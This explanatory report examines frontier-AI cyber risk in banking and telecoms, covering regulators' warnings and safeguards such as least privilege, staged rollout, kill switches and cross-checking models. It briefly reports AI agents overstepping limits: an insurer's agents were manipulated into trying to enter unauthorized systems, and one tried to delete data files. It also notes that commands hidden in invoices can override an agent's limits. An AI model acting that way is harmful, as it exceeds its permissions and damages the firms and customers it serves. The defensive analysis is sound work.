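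The authorities also disagree about who benefits from AI. The IMF says attackers have the advantage, because they can find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can fix it. The ESRB expects attackers to gain more in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit gradually over the next few years. Its board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to an ESRB press release.

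The Bank of England describes three possible outcomes but gives no probabilities for them. It says the outcome depends on how much AI models improve, how soon criminals get hold of them and how quickly firms adapt. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers, although constant patching still causes some outages. In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier or a telecoms network affects many firms at once. In the worst case, the backlog of known flaws grows sharply and attackers hit several institutions and suppliers together.

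In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, told their chief executives on 7 July to submit an action plan by 31 October. Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, described the risks as faster and larger versions of existing ones, and as a lasting change. The plans had to cover quicker patching, better detection of attacks and checks on suppliers, as well as the longer-term work of replacing outdated systems and preparing to recover from an attack. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September to the following February.

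The letter went to 110 banks, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) says it also covered the European units of the US banks JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. At the end of July, the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, securities markets and insurance added a joint statement, summarised in A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

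Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote the last of the five as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). His letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors calls the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern", according to the FSB's press release (2026). Bailey focused more than the others on the companies that build the models. According to the Hindustan Times, he wrote that many jurisdictions have no procedures for managing how these companies develop and release models, and he asked governments to make safe release a priority.

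| Assessment | Who gains more from AI? | Its most distinctive request |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, May | Attackers | Stop breaches from spreading, and help poorer countries |
| ESRB, July | Attackers, in the short to medium term | Give the EU timely access to new models |
| Bank of England, July | Depends on three factors | Prepare for several firms failing together |
| Buch for the ECB, July | No verdict | An action plan from every large bank |
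| FSB chair, August | No verdict | Safe release of models |

All five authors are responsible for financial stability and would not want to have missed a warning, which may make their assessments more pessimistic. Their advice is sensible even if they overstate the danger, because faster repairs and better recovery would also help after an ordinary outage.

### After the October deadline

The ECB promised to compare the action plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It did not promise to publish them, and there seem to be no public results yet.

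On 19 November, the ECB published its yearly review of the banks it supervises. The review found weaknesses in cybersecurity, supplier management or IT controls at 92% of banks (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*). Nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The 92% figure combines several kinds of weakness and doesn't show how serious each one was. The ECB presumably did most of this work before the plans arrived, so the review offers little evidence on whether they will help.

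For 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans inspections of banks' cybersecurity and suppliers, tests in which specialists try to break in, and an analysis of AI-driven threats, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026).

According to the Reuters article of 13 October, some euro-area banks still had significant gaps. Supervisors had asked them to map where they and their suppliers used AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. A senior executive at a large European bank, speaking anonymously, feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. This is one person's opinion, but the executive had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

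### Using the same models for defence

Banks can use frontier models to find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers find them. UK supervisors are asking banks to do this and to patch faster, and one Reuters source said the banks were doing a good job so far. The IMF says AI can also help developers remove flaws before they release new software, which avoids having to patch those flaws later. Banks also use AI to detect intruders and respond to them.

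According to the Bank of England, after finding a flaw, defenders must confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, assign it to the right team, and write, test and safely install a fix. Suppose the whole process takes 30 days, including ten for the search. If AI cuts the search to one day, the process still takes 21 days, a saving of 30%. An attacker only has to find a flaw and build an exploit, so the same model might cut the attacker's time by 90%. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that everyone has overlooked.

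Automating the rest of the defender's work would narrow this difference, but Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that attack and defence at machine speed could outpace human response. An automated defence that mistook normal traffic for an attack might disconnect a shared payment service within seconds. The Bank of England counts both such a defensive shutdown and an actual break-in among the ways trouble at one supplier could reach many firms.

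### Who gets to use the best models?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offers a restricted version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work. These limits keep the models from most criminals but also from many defenders. European banks and regulators complained to Reuters that they had little access to Mythos and feared US banks would get to test new models first. The ESRB adds that smaller institutions have less money and fewer specialists, and that the weakest firm could endanger the rest. A government can also withdraw access that a bank relies on, as the loss of two models in June showed.

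Small banks could get help from large technology suppliers. The ECB said in November that these suppliers often have privileged access to the most capable models and know how to use them, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Moving to such a supplier may well make an individual bank safer, but it also adds to the concentration described in the previous section, so a successful attack on the supplier would hit more banks.

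Restricted access gives defenders only a limited head start. The Bank of England cites evidence from AISI that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. By that estimate, criminals could download a model as capable as April's Mythos Preview sometime between August and December 2026. The ECB's deadline fell within that period, and banks only had to submit a plan by then. The Bank notes that the danger could come sooner, because open-weight models are cheaper to run and may be good enough for attackers before they fully catch up.

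### Does attack or defence gain more?

On the arguments above, attackers have the advantage for now, mainly because banks cannot install patches as quickly as AI can find flaws. In the longer run, defenders benefit because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and once they remove a flaw, no future attacker can use it. The length of the dangerous period depends more on how fast banks and their suppliers can safely change old systems than on the AI models.

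Telecommunications operators face the same choice, and Pearce reports that frontier models are exposing new security risks for them too. But the official assessments come from financial authorities, who treat phone networks mostly as something banks depend on. There seems to be no comparable public assessment of the operators themselves.

Incident figures do not yet show a wave of successful attacks. CNA reports that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of those incidents had little impact. About a fifth of cyber incidents began at outside suppliers. These figures are only mildly reassuring, because Mythos Preview appeared 15 months into that 21-month period and few attackers could use a model like it even after that. They also exclude break-ins that banks have not yet noticed.

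## Which safeguards keep a failure from spreading?

Banks, exchanges and phone companies are extending to AI many of the safeguards they built for ordinary software. Some act before an AI component does anything, some during a disturbance, and some only after the damage is done. Nearly all the evidence on how they perform comes from ordinary software, and several have made failures worse.

### Limits on what an agent may do

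A bank might let an AI agent pay invoices of up to £1,000, and only to suppliers already on a list. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs. For agents that handle money, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested in its June 2026 draft guidance that firms require a second approval above a certain value, keep agents from reaching payment systems directly and record every transaction.

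Ordinary software between the agent and the payment system should enforce the agent's limits. If a limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a command hidden in an invoice may override it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer found during tests that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

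A limit on single actions may not restrict their total. The £1,000 cap would allow 50 payments of £990 unless the bank also capped the daily sum. One firm's limits also cannot control what many firms do together, since a bank run can happen even if every withdrawal stays within its limit.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company installs a change for a few users first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, a supplier's fraud model checked 20 million payments a day, and an update raised the share of honest payments it blocked from 0.1% to 2%. If the supplier had first sent 1% of payments to the new version, wrongly blocked payments in that group would have jumped from about 8 an hour to 167. The supplier could have withdrawn the update after a few hundred mistakes, whereas the full release caused 400,000 a day.

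A trial without failures can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each decision fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A run of 3,000 decisions without a failure therefore suggests a failure rate below one in 1,000.

A staged rollout catches faults early only if later conditions resemble the trial. Microsoft installed a faulty gateway fix over several weeks, but the defect appeared only months later, under an unusual load. Some faults also depend on how many users have the new version. Trading agents that handle 1% of a market barely move prices, so they cannot trigger one another's trades. At 40% they might, and the early stages of the rollout would not have revealed the problem.

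### Human approval

A person who reviews an action before it takes effect can catch mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. A clerk might notice that a supplier's new bank account is in the wrong country and phone the supplier to check.

Review takes a lot of time, however. If an agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to check, the bank needs about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If people check only the riskiest 2%, one person can do the job, but 9,800 payments go through without review.

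Reviewers also become less attentive when mistakes are rare. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Checking payments is a different task, but an agent that errs once in 1,000 payments would give its reviewer even less practice at finding errors. As an agent becomes more reliable, its reviewer could therefore miss a larger share of its errors.

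The FSB's draft recommended rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who approve everything. Airports deal with the same problem by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays their security staff check. A bank could similarly add false payments to those its reviewers check.

### Trading halts and price bands

Exchanges can stop trading across a whole market when prices fall too quickly. The US thresholds are based on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen from the previous day's close.

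| Fall in the index | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|
| 7% | Pause trading for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Pause trading for another 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | End trading for the day, at any time |

US exchanges also set a price band for each share, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares of large companies above $3, the band is normally 5% either way, so a share with an average price of $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. The band is 10% for most other shares above $3, and wider for cheaper shares. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

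A trading halt interrupts the feedback loop in which falling prices trigger more selling, and gives buyers time to return. A five-second pause was enough to do this in the 2010 flash crash. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, triggering a halt each time, but it never fell 13%, the threshold for a second halt.

Halts can also speed up selling, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. Trading paused after a 5% move in the index and closed for the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and regulators then dropped the scheme. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile and the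 halt more likely. A trading program that learns by trial and error could plausibly discover that it pays to sell just before the threshold is reached.

Pausing trading in one security can disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it owns, so traders had trouble pricing funds while some of those shares were paused.

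### Kill switches and rate limits

A kill switch stops one program without stopping the whole market. EU rules require firms that trade with algorithms to be able to cancel all their open orders immediately. In 2012, ordinary trading software at Knight Capital malfunctioned and built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Software that did could have stopped the trading within about a second.

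Stopping a program does not reverse what it has already done. Even if Knight had reacted after five minutes, it would still have had to get rid of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of shares. Staff must also know which program to stop, and Knight's staff did not.

A *rate limit* slows a program down without stopping it, for example by allowing no more than ten orders a second. It gives people time to notice a runaway loop, but it can also block a legitimate surge. After a storm, thousands of people call their families at the same time, and a limit that doesn't allow for such surges will block many of the calls.

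### Isolating part of a network

Operators can divide a network into segments with few connections between them. An attacker who takes over an agent that reads a bank's email should then be unable to reach the payment system. Segments can also contain an overload, but this has a downside.

Isolating groups of servers from each other makes large failures rarer but smaller ones more common. The ten servers in the earlier example, each handling 75 requests a second, can keep running after two breakdowns but not three. If the operator splits them into two separate groups of five, three breakdowns stop only one group. But two breakdowns in the same group are now enough to stop half the service.

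Segmentation also works only if the segments are truly separate. A shared login service or control network can bring them all down. In Microsoft's November outage, barriers that should have contained the overload failed.

It is sometimes safest for a failing segment to switch off completely. If a mast stops transmitting when it loses the core network, phones can make emergency calls through another company's network. Many phones could not do this during the Rogers outage. Telecoms engineers call such a shutdown *wilting*.

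### When people are too slow and stopping is dangerous

People can't approve each decision made by a fraud model or a program that aims radio beams, because the decision has to take effect within seconds or milliseconds. An automatic stop is fast enough, but it can go off by mistake. If it checks a payment service once a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it will shut down a healthy service about every 12 days. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent some false stops, but it would also delay necessary ones, and whatever caused the first false alarm may well cause the next two.

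Whether to stop depends on the harm on each side. Let D be the extra harm from carrying on when there is a real fault, S the harm from stopping when there is none, and q the probability of a fault. Stopping is better when

q × D > (1 − q) × S, or q > S/(S + D).

A single company-wide rule for kill switches would be a mistake, because the harm from a runaway fault, relative to the harm from a needless stop, differs between systems. To use invented figures, a runaway fault in a trading program might do 49 times as much harm as a needless stop, so the firm should stop the program once the probability of such a fault reaches 2%. For a system that carries emergency calls, the ratio might be reversed, and the operator should keep it running until the probability reaches 98%.

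When an AI system fails, switching to fixed settings or simple rules is often better than stopping the service or letting the AI continue. If the AI tunes antennas, the operator can freeze the settings at their last good values, and phones will keep working. A fraud model is harder to remove because every payment passes through it, but a bank could switch to simple rules, such as approving small payments and asking customers to confirm large ones. Card networks already do something similar when a bank's computers do not respond. They approve or refuse payments for the bank under rules agreed beforehand. Visa calls this stand-in processing.

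This arrangement gives people the decisions they have time to make. People choose the thresholds and simple rules in advance, software switches over within milliseconds, and people decide when it is safe to switch back. The FSB's draft also counted a gradual handover from AI to people as a kind of kill switch.

Switching to simple rules when an alarm goes off still has weaknesses. Simple rules let through more fraud, so criminals may try to set off the alarm on purpose. If 100 banks use the same alarm, they may all switch at once, and the people who have to decide about restarting will face confused customers from all 100 banks.

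### Rollback, manual fallback and rebuilding

The obvious remedy for a bad update is a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. It works well if the old version is still available and compatible with the systems around it. At Knight Capital, removing the new code made the failure worse because the old code contained the faulty function. A rollback also cannot recall money that has already left the bank. To roll back an AI agent, the bank needs to restore its instructions, permissions and connected tools as well as the model, since a change to any of them can alter what the agent does.

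If no version works, people can take over the job. The FSB's draft recommended that firms plan to switch to another supplier or continue the service by hand if they lose an AI supplier. If an agent answers 5,000 customer emails a day and an employee can answer 40, the bank needs 125 employees to replace it. If the bank has kept only 25, they can answer a fifth of the emails, so it should decide beforehand which ones matter most and give those employees regular practice.

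An older program can be a more practical fallback than having people take over. One large bank in the FSB's case studies tested a machine-learning model for its trading business, but the model did not consistently beat the existing non-AI one. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Even if it had launched the new model, it would have been wise to keep the old one ready as a fallback.

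The last resort is to rebuild systems on empty machines from clean copies. The shipping company Maersk had to do this in 2017 after the malicious program NotPetya, which involved no AI, spread through its network. Its chairman said staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. According to *Wired*, the company found only one intact copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. That copy was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

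Banks should not rely on that kind of luck. Many US banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme whose members store a protected copy of customers' account data every night, separate from their own networks. But restoring a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data takes about nine days over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A bank that rents its AI also cannot rebuild it, because the supplier holds the model.

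### Can two AI models check each other?

Firms that use different models can avoid sharing the same flaw, and a single firm can use one model to check another. Engineers tried this kind of checking with ordinary software long ago. They had separate teams write programs for the same task and compared the answers. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two will fail together once in a million cases.

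John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two US universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran each on a million more cases.

The programs were reliable, failing in only 0.07% of cases on average, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once. Supporters of the method objected that the students had not followed its full development process, but the result still means that nobody can simply assume programs will fail independently.

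The programmers had often made different mistakes, but in the same difficult cases. A model published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 explains why that matters. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails in a particular case. θ is high for hard cases and low for easy ones. For two programs written independently,

chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all cases are equally hard. If 1% of cases each cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, a program fails in 0.5% of cases on average. Two programs fail together in 0.25% of cases, 100 times the rate if their failures were independent.

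The same problem limits how well AI models can check each other. If two models each get a yes-or-no decision wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the second will miss a share p + r(1 − p) of the first one's errors. For example, if each model has an error rate of 2%, the first will get 200 of 10,000 payments wrong. The second would miss 4 of those errors if the models' errors were independent, but 86 if they had a correlation of 0.42, the figure measured in 2026 between frontier models from different providers.

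A second model still catches the other 114 errors, but a bank that expected only 4 to get through would be badly mistaken. If both models were equally accurate, pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one would cut the misses to about 18, at the measured correlation of 0.07. The correlation for payment decisions could be quite different.

A check that uses different information may be a better safeguard than a second model reading the same invoice. Text hidden in the invoice might fool both models, but it would not change the supplier's previous account number, which ordinary software can compare with the one on the invoice. A member of staff can also phone the supplier.

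When banks use different models, one model's failure affects fewer of them. Suppose 100 banks all use one model, and it fails seriously on one day a year. If they split evenly among four equally reliable models that fail independently, there will usually be four bad days a year, each affecting 25 banks. Each bank still has one bad day a year, but far fewer banks have it at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of banks affected on a given day, total harm drops by three-quarters. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because different models share many errors and may run in the same cloud. Banks and regulators would also have four models to test and repair instead of one.

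### The FSB's October 2026 guidance

The FSB published its final guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 practices for financial firms, four on running the whole organisation and eight on managing AI from first plan to retirement. In brief, they are as follows:

1. The board and senior managers match the use of AI to the firm's strategy and the risks it accepts.
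2. The firm decides who is responsible for what.
3. It includes AI in its ordinary risk management and records where it uses AI.
4. It updates its skills and controls as the technology changes.
5. It assesses the importance and risk of each use, before launch and afterwards.
6. It chooses models that suit the task and its risks.
7. It keeps the data accurate, complete and secure.
8. It finds out how far it can explain a system's results, and adds other controls where it cannot.
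9. It tests systems and keeps monitoring their performance.
10. People oversee each system as closely as its risk, complexity and autonomy require.
11. The firm prepares for AI-related cyberattacks.
12. It manages its dependence on outside AI suppliers, including concentration and the loss of a supplier.

The practices are voluntary, and DIGIT reports that smaller firms and less risky uses may need less. Supervisors could still come to judge firms by these practices.

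The biggest changes from the June draft concern agents. According to CNA, the FSB now says that closer human oversight will be critical in riskier uses, and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that each firm should base these triggers on the risks of the particular use. A bank might, for example, require approval when an agent pays a new recipient, spends more than £10,000 or asks for access to another system. Such triggers suit work that can wait an hour, but they don't help with a fraud model that must answer in a fraction of a second.

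The FSB also withdrew its draft advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", which had suggested adapting staff controls to agents as firms used more of them. The comparison is partly useful because employees also have limited permissions and managers who check their work. But the FSB warns in its final guidance that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Their abilities can also change when they get new tools or instructions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An employee who has handled invoices well for a year will probably do so next week, but an agent may behave differently after an overnight update. If a firm runs a thousand copies of that agent, they could all make the same mistake at once.

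The FSB said it strengthened this part because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks and controls that agents involve. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, had asked the FSB for broad principles and did not want the practices or case studies to become detailed rules (GFMA, 2026). The FSB kept the practices voluntary, as they had been in the draft, and let firms choose their own triggers. This largely gave the industry the flexibility it wanted, although the advice on agents became stricter.

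Some banks share the FSB's caution about agents. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, said the bank planned to deploy agents in 2026 that run on their own for hours, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. He said longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns. The FSB's draft also described using AI to watch other AI and alert people to problems, which may be the only affordable way to supervise thousands of agents. But by the arithmetic above, a monitoring system that uses a model similar to the agents' will miss many of their errors.

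The guidance has important gaps. The FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, although some of them would help, as the law firm Orrick (2026) noted of the draft. The practices are also mainly for individual firms. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, from a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". A bank can follow all 12 practices and still not know that 99 others have given their agents the same trigger for withdrawing money. The draft did suggest sharing information about near-misses and running joint exercises with AI suppliers, which could reveal some of these overlaps. The FSB's remit does not cover phone companies, even though the banks' fallback plans depend on them.

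## What evidence would show that the connected whole is secure and harmless?

A bank's tests of its own safeguards cannot show how they will work when a hundred other companies react to the same problem. Evidence about the whole system has to come from a mixture of attack tests, rehearsals, simulations and records of past failures. Most of the existing evidence is about ordinary software and the people who run it, and very little is about AI outside laboratories.

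### Why passing every test is not enough

Suppose a payment service and its suppliers use 200 components, some AI and some ordinary programs. These form 19,900 pairs. A single test system that spent an hour on each pair would need more than two years to test them all. Some problems appear only when three components run at once, and there are about 1.3 million groups of three.

Most pairs of systems never affect each other, so engineers could skip those pairs if they could identify them. But in the implicit conflicts between mobile-network programs described earlier, nobody has noticed that the two programs are linked.

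Test results also go out of date. A change to one component means retesting the 199 pairs it belongs to, so if all 200 components change once a month, engineers would have to run 39,800 pair tests a month.

### Three hundred quiet years

Watching the real system avoids the problem of choosing what to test, but it takes far too long. By the rule used in the previous section, n independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If each trial is a year of the whole financial system, we would need about 300 years without a collapse to show that collapses happen less than once a century. A single collapse during that time would raise the requirement to about 470 years.

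Pooling data from several countries adds less evidence than it would if their systems were independent. Ten countries with independent systems could collect 300 years of experience in 30 years. But banks in different countries use many of the same cloud services and models, so a year without incidents in France is partly the same observation as a year without incidents in Germany.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the observation period. If a supplier replaces its model every month, nobody has more than a month's experience of the current version, and a month without failures rules out only rates above 36 failures a year. Experience with older versions is still useful evidence if updates rarely make failures more likely, but somebody would have to justify that assumption.

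The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument about safety-critical software in 1993. Someone who knows only that a program has run for ten years without failing should give it roughly even odds of running another ten without a failure.

Years without an incident are even weaker evidence of security against attacks than of safety from accidents, because an attacker can wait for the worst moment. Nagaraj and Lee make this point in their mathematical account of AI agents, in which an attacker chooses what would otherwise be left to chance, including the timing.

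### What tests inside one firm can show

Banks routinely check their models through *model validation*, in which staff who did not build a model examine its data and assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened, and can demand changes. The Bank of England issued principles for this in 2023 that cover AI along with older kinds of model, and planned to build on them in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

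Validation finds real faults. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations of the models, mostly conventional statistical ones, that 65 large banks used to calculate their capital needs. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital they must hold, by about €275 billion. But a validator at one bank cannot know that nine other banks will cut their lending on the same day.

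In attack tests, specialists look for weaknesses that an intruder could use. Under the UK's CBEST programme, they study who might attack a particular bank or exchange, then imitate those attackers against its live systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 assessments, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had unpatched systems or weak passwords, and some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poor separation between parts of a network let the testers move from one system to another. Yet the firms had rated their own handling of threat information above target in every category. The tests and the ratings measured different things, but the contrast is a good reason not to accept self-assessment in place of a test.

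We cannot calculate a success rate from the figure of 469, because the review does not give the number of tactics that failed. Attack tests are also much better at revealing weaknesses than at showing that none remain. Even if a firm kept every tester out, another team might have found a way in.

The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. DORA requires financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo a threat-led test on live systems at least every three years, with an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. A model that changes monthly would go through about 36 versions between tests three years apart. DORA also allows several firms to test a shared supplier together, which could reveal more about the connected whole than testing each firm separately.

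### Rehearsing a shutdown

Sector-wide exercises are better suited to finding problems between firms. On 2 October 2024 the UK financial sector took part in SIMEX 24, which simulated an infrastructure failure that forced the whole sector to shut down and restart. The Bank of England's announcement, *SIMEX 24* (2024), states that the exercise tested the sector's shared crisis response plan, but gives no findings. Taylor Wessing's *Bank of England announces completion of latest exercise* (2024) places it in a series with exercises in 2018 and 2022.

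The authorities published brief findings from the 2018 exercise, which simulated a major cyberattack. According to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019), firms had carried out the recommendations of the previous exercise, and the 2018 exercise revealed more to improve. It also rehearsed the group in which senior executives and the authorities talk to each other during a crisis. These rehearsals are worth having even when they predict nothing, because a fault such as a broken phone tree is easy to fix before a crisis.

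In the Bank's more detailed 2024 cyber stress test, volunteer providers and users of wholesale payment services, which handle large payments between institutions, worked through three versions of an attack that affected the settlement of transactions: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that the volunteers had mature plans but did not fully understand how disruption at their firms could threaten financial stability, or how much disruption the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) would tolerate.

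Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) also reports that wholesale payment services are so complex and specialised that customers may be unable to replace one or move to another. A bank whose fallback plan was to switch providers would have learned from the test that the plan might not work.

These exercises test how people respond to events the organisers thought of. Organisers in 2021 would probably not have scripted a security company's update crashing 8.5 million computers. An AI agent that acts within seconds may also have done its damage before anybody joins the first conference call.

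### Has anyone tested banks, markets and telecoms together?

The closest recent example may be Quantum Dawn VIII, an exercise that the US securities industry association SIFMA ran in November 2025. Its scenario combined a severe hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a central piece of market infrastructure and a cyberattack that exploited a previously unknown flaw. According to SIFMA (2026), nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 institutions took part.

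The script for SIFMA's exercise included a telecommunications failure, but the listed participants were financial firms, central banks, police and government agencies, with no phone companies. SIFMA plans to better understand how finance depends on telecommunications and cloud suppliers. It also concluded that the exercise showed the sector's confidence in its ability to respond, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration of that ability.

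In the 2022 Locked Shields exercise, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, national teams defended the simulated systems of an imaginary country, including a central bank's financial messaging and a 5G mobile network. The exercise tested how security specialists handled attacks on both sectors. It did not cover accidents or test the banks and operators that run the real systems.

Governments do not publish every exercise, so a fuller test may exist. A useful one would have bank staff try to make payments between banks while a telecoms operator's engineers tried to restore the network the banks were using. Participants in the FCA's *Defence, Security, and Resilience Lab* noted that power and telecommunications lie outside the financial sector's control, which is presumably one reason such tests are hard to arrange.

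### Simulated markets and copied networks

Researchers can crash a simulated stock market thousands of times to see what happens, which they can't do with a real one. The crashes in the AI trader experiments described earlier can serve as counterexamples to the claim that well-behaved agents are safe together.

A simulation without a crash proves much less. Suppose researchers simulate a million years of trading and find no crash, but there is, say, a 10% chance that their simulation omits a mechanism that would cause a crash every ten years. That possibility alone gives an expected rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 crashes a year, or one a century. Researchers could lower this estimate only by comparing the simulation with real markets, not by simulating another million years.

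That comparison is largely missing for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is fitting their model to data from real deployments and markets.

The Bank of England has tried another approach, asking roughly 50 real firms, including banks, how they would respond to a severe market shock. Its system-wide exploratory scenario, which the Bank of England (2024) describes as the first exercise of its kind anywhere, ran over two rounds so that firms could respond to one another's actions. Some investment funds expected to borrow more from banks in the crisis than the banks said they would lend.

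A test inside one fund would have missed that, because the fund would have assumed that the loan was available. *The SWES* (Foulger, 2024), a speech on the results, concludes more broadly that firms can each behave rationally and still create a risk together. The exercise did not test AI. A treasurer can say how she would probably react to a price fall, but a firm that uses an AI agent may not know how the agent would react until it runs the agent.

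A telecommunications operator can judge its digital twin by comparing the twin's predictions with the results of real changes. If the predictions are right for 980 of 1,000 routine changes, the twin is probably reliable for routine changes, but it may not be reliable for the unusual changes that large outages tend to follow. Orange's test system could not simulate rising traffic, which overwhelmed the real servers in 2021. A twin of a phone network also does not normally model banks, so it cannot show how many card payments would fail.

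### Learning from failures that almost happened

Incident reports describe the real system, including the connections that a simulation leaves out. For 2021, national authorities reported 168 significant telecommunications incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. System failures caused about 59% of them and malicious acts 8%. Passing every attack test would therefore have addressed only a small share of that year's incidents.

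Incident reports leave out the times when the same mistake did no harm. They may also omit whether AI was involved, and companies facing lawsuits have reasons to say little. Near misses are more common than disasters, and companies lose less by disclosing them, although they are also less obliged to do so.

Near misses offer a partial way around the 300-year wait. The US nuclear regulator has used them since 1979 to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. The idea is to break a disaster into steps that are common enough to count. Suppose two dangerous updates a year reach a payment service's suppliers, a staged rollout misses one in ten of them, and the fallback system then fails one time in 20. The expected rate of collapse is

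2 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.01 a year,

or once a century. The firms could measure each part within a few years. For instance, 60 successful fallback drills in a row would suggest a failure rate below 5%.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the fallback uses the same network as the monitoring for the rollout, one fault may disable both. In the worst case, every failure of the fallback happens when the rollout has also missed the problem, and the rate is 2 × 1/20, or once every ten years. The records for each safeguard would be the same whether or not the failures were independent, so the firms need to check specifically for shared causes.

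### The call for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the UK's financial authorities, said they were not doing enough about AI. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that neither authority was running AI-specific tests of markets or cyber defences at the time.

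The Bank rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". In its April reply, it said it was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. The FPC had also asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The FCA pointed to its conversations with firms, a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, and a "sandbox" in which firms can try out AI. A sandbox helps test a product, but it does not show what happens when 50 firms launch similar ones.

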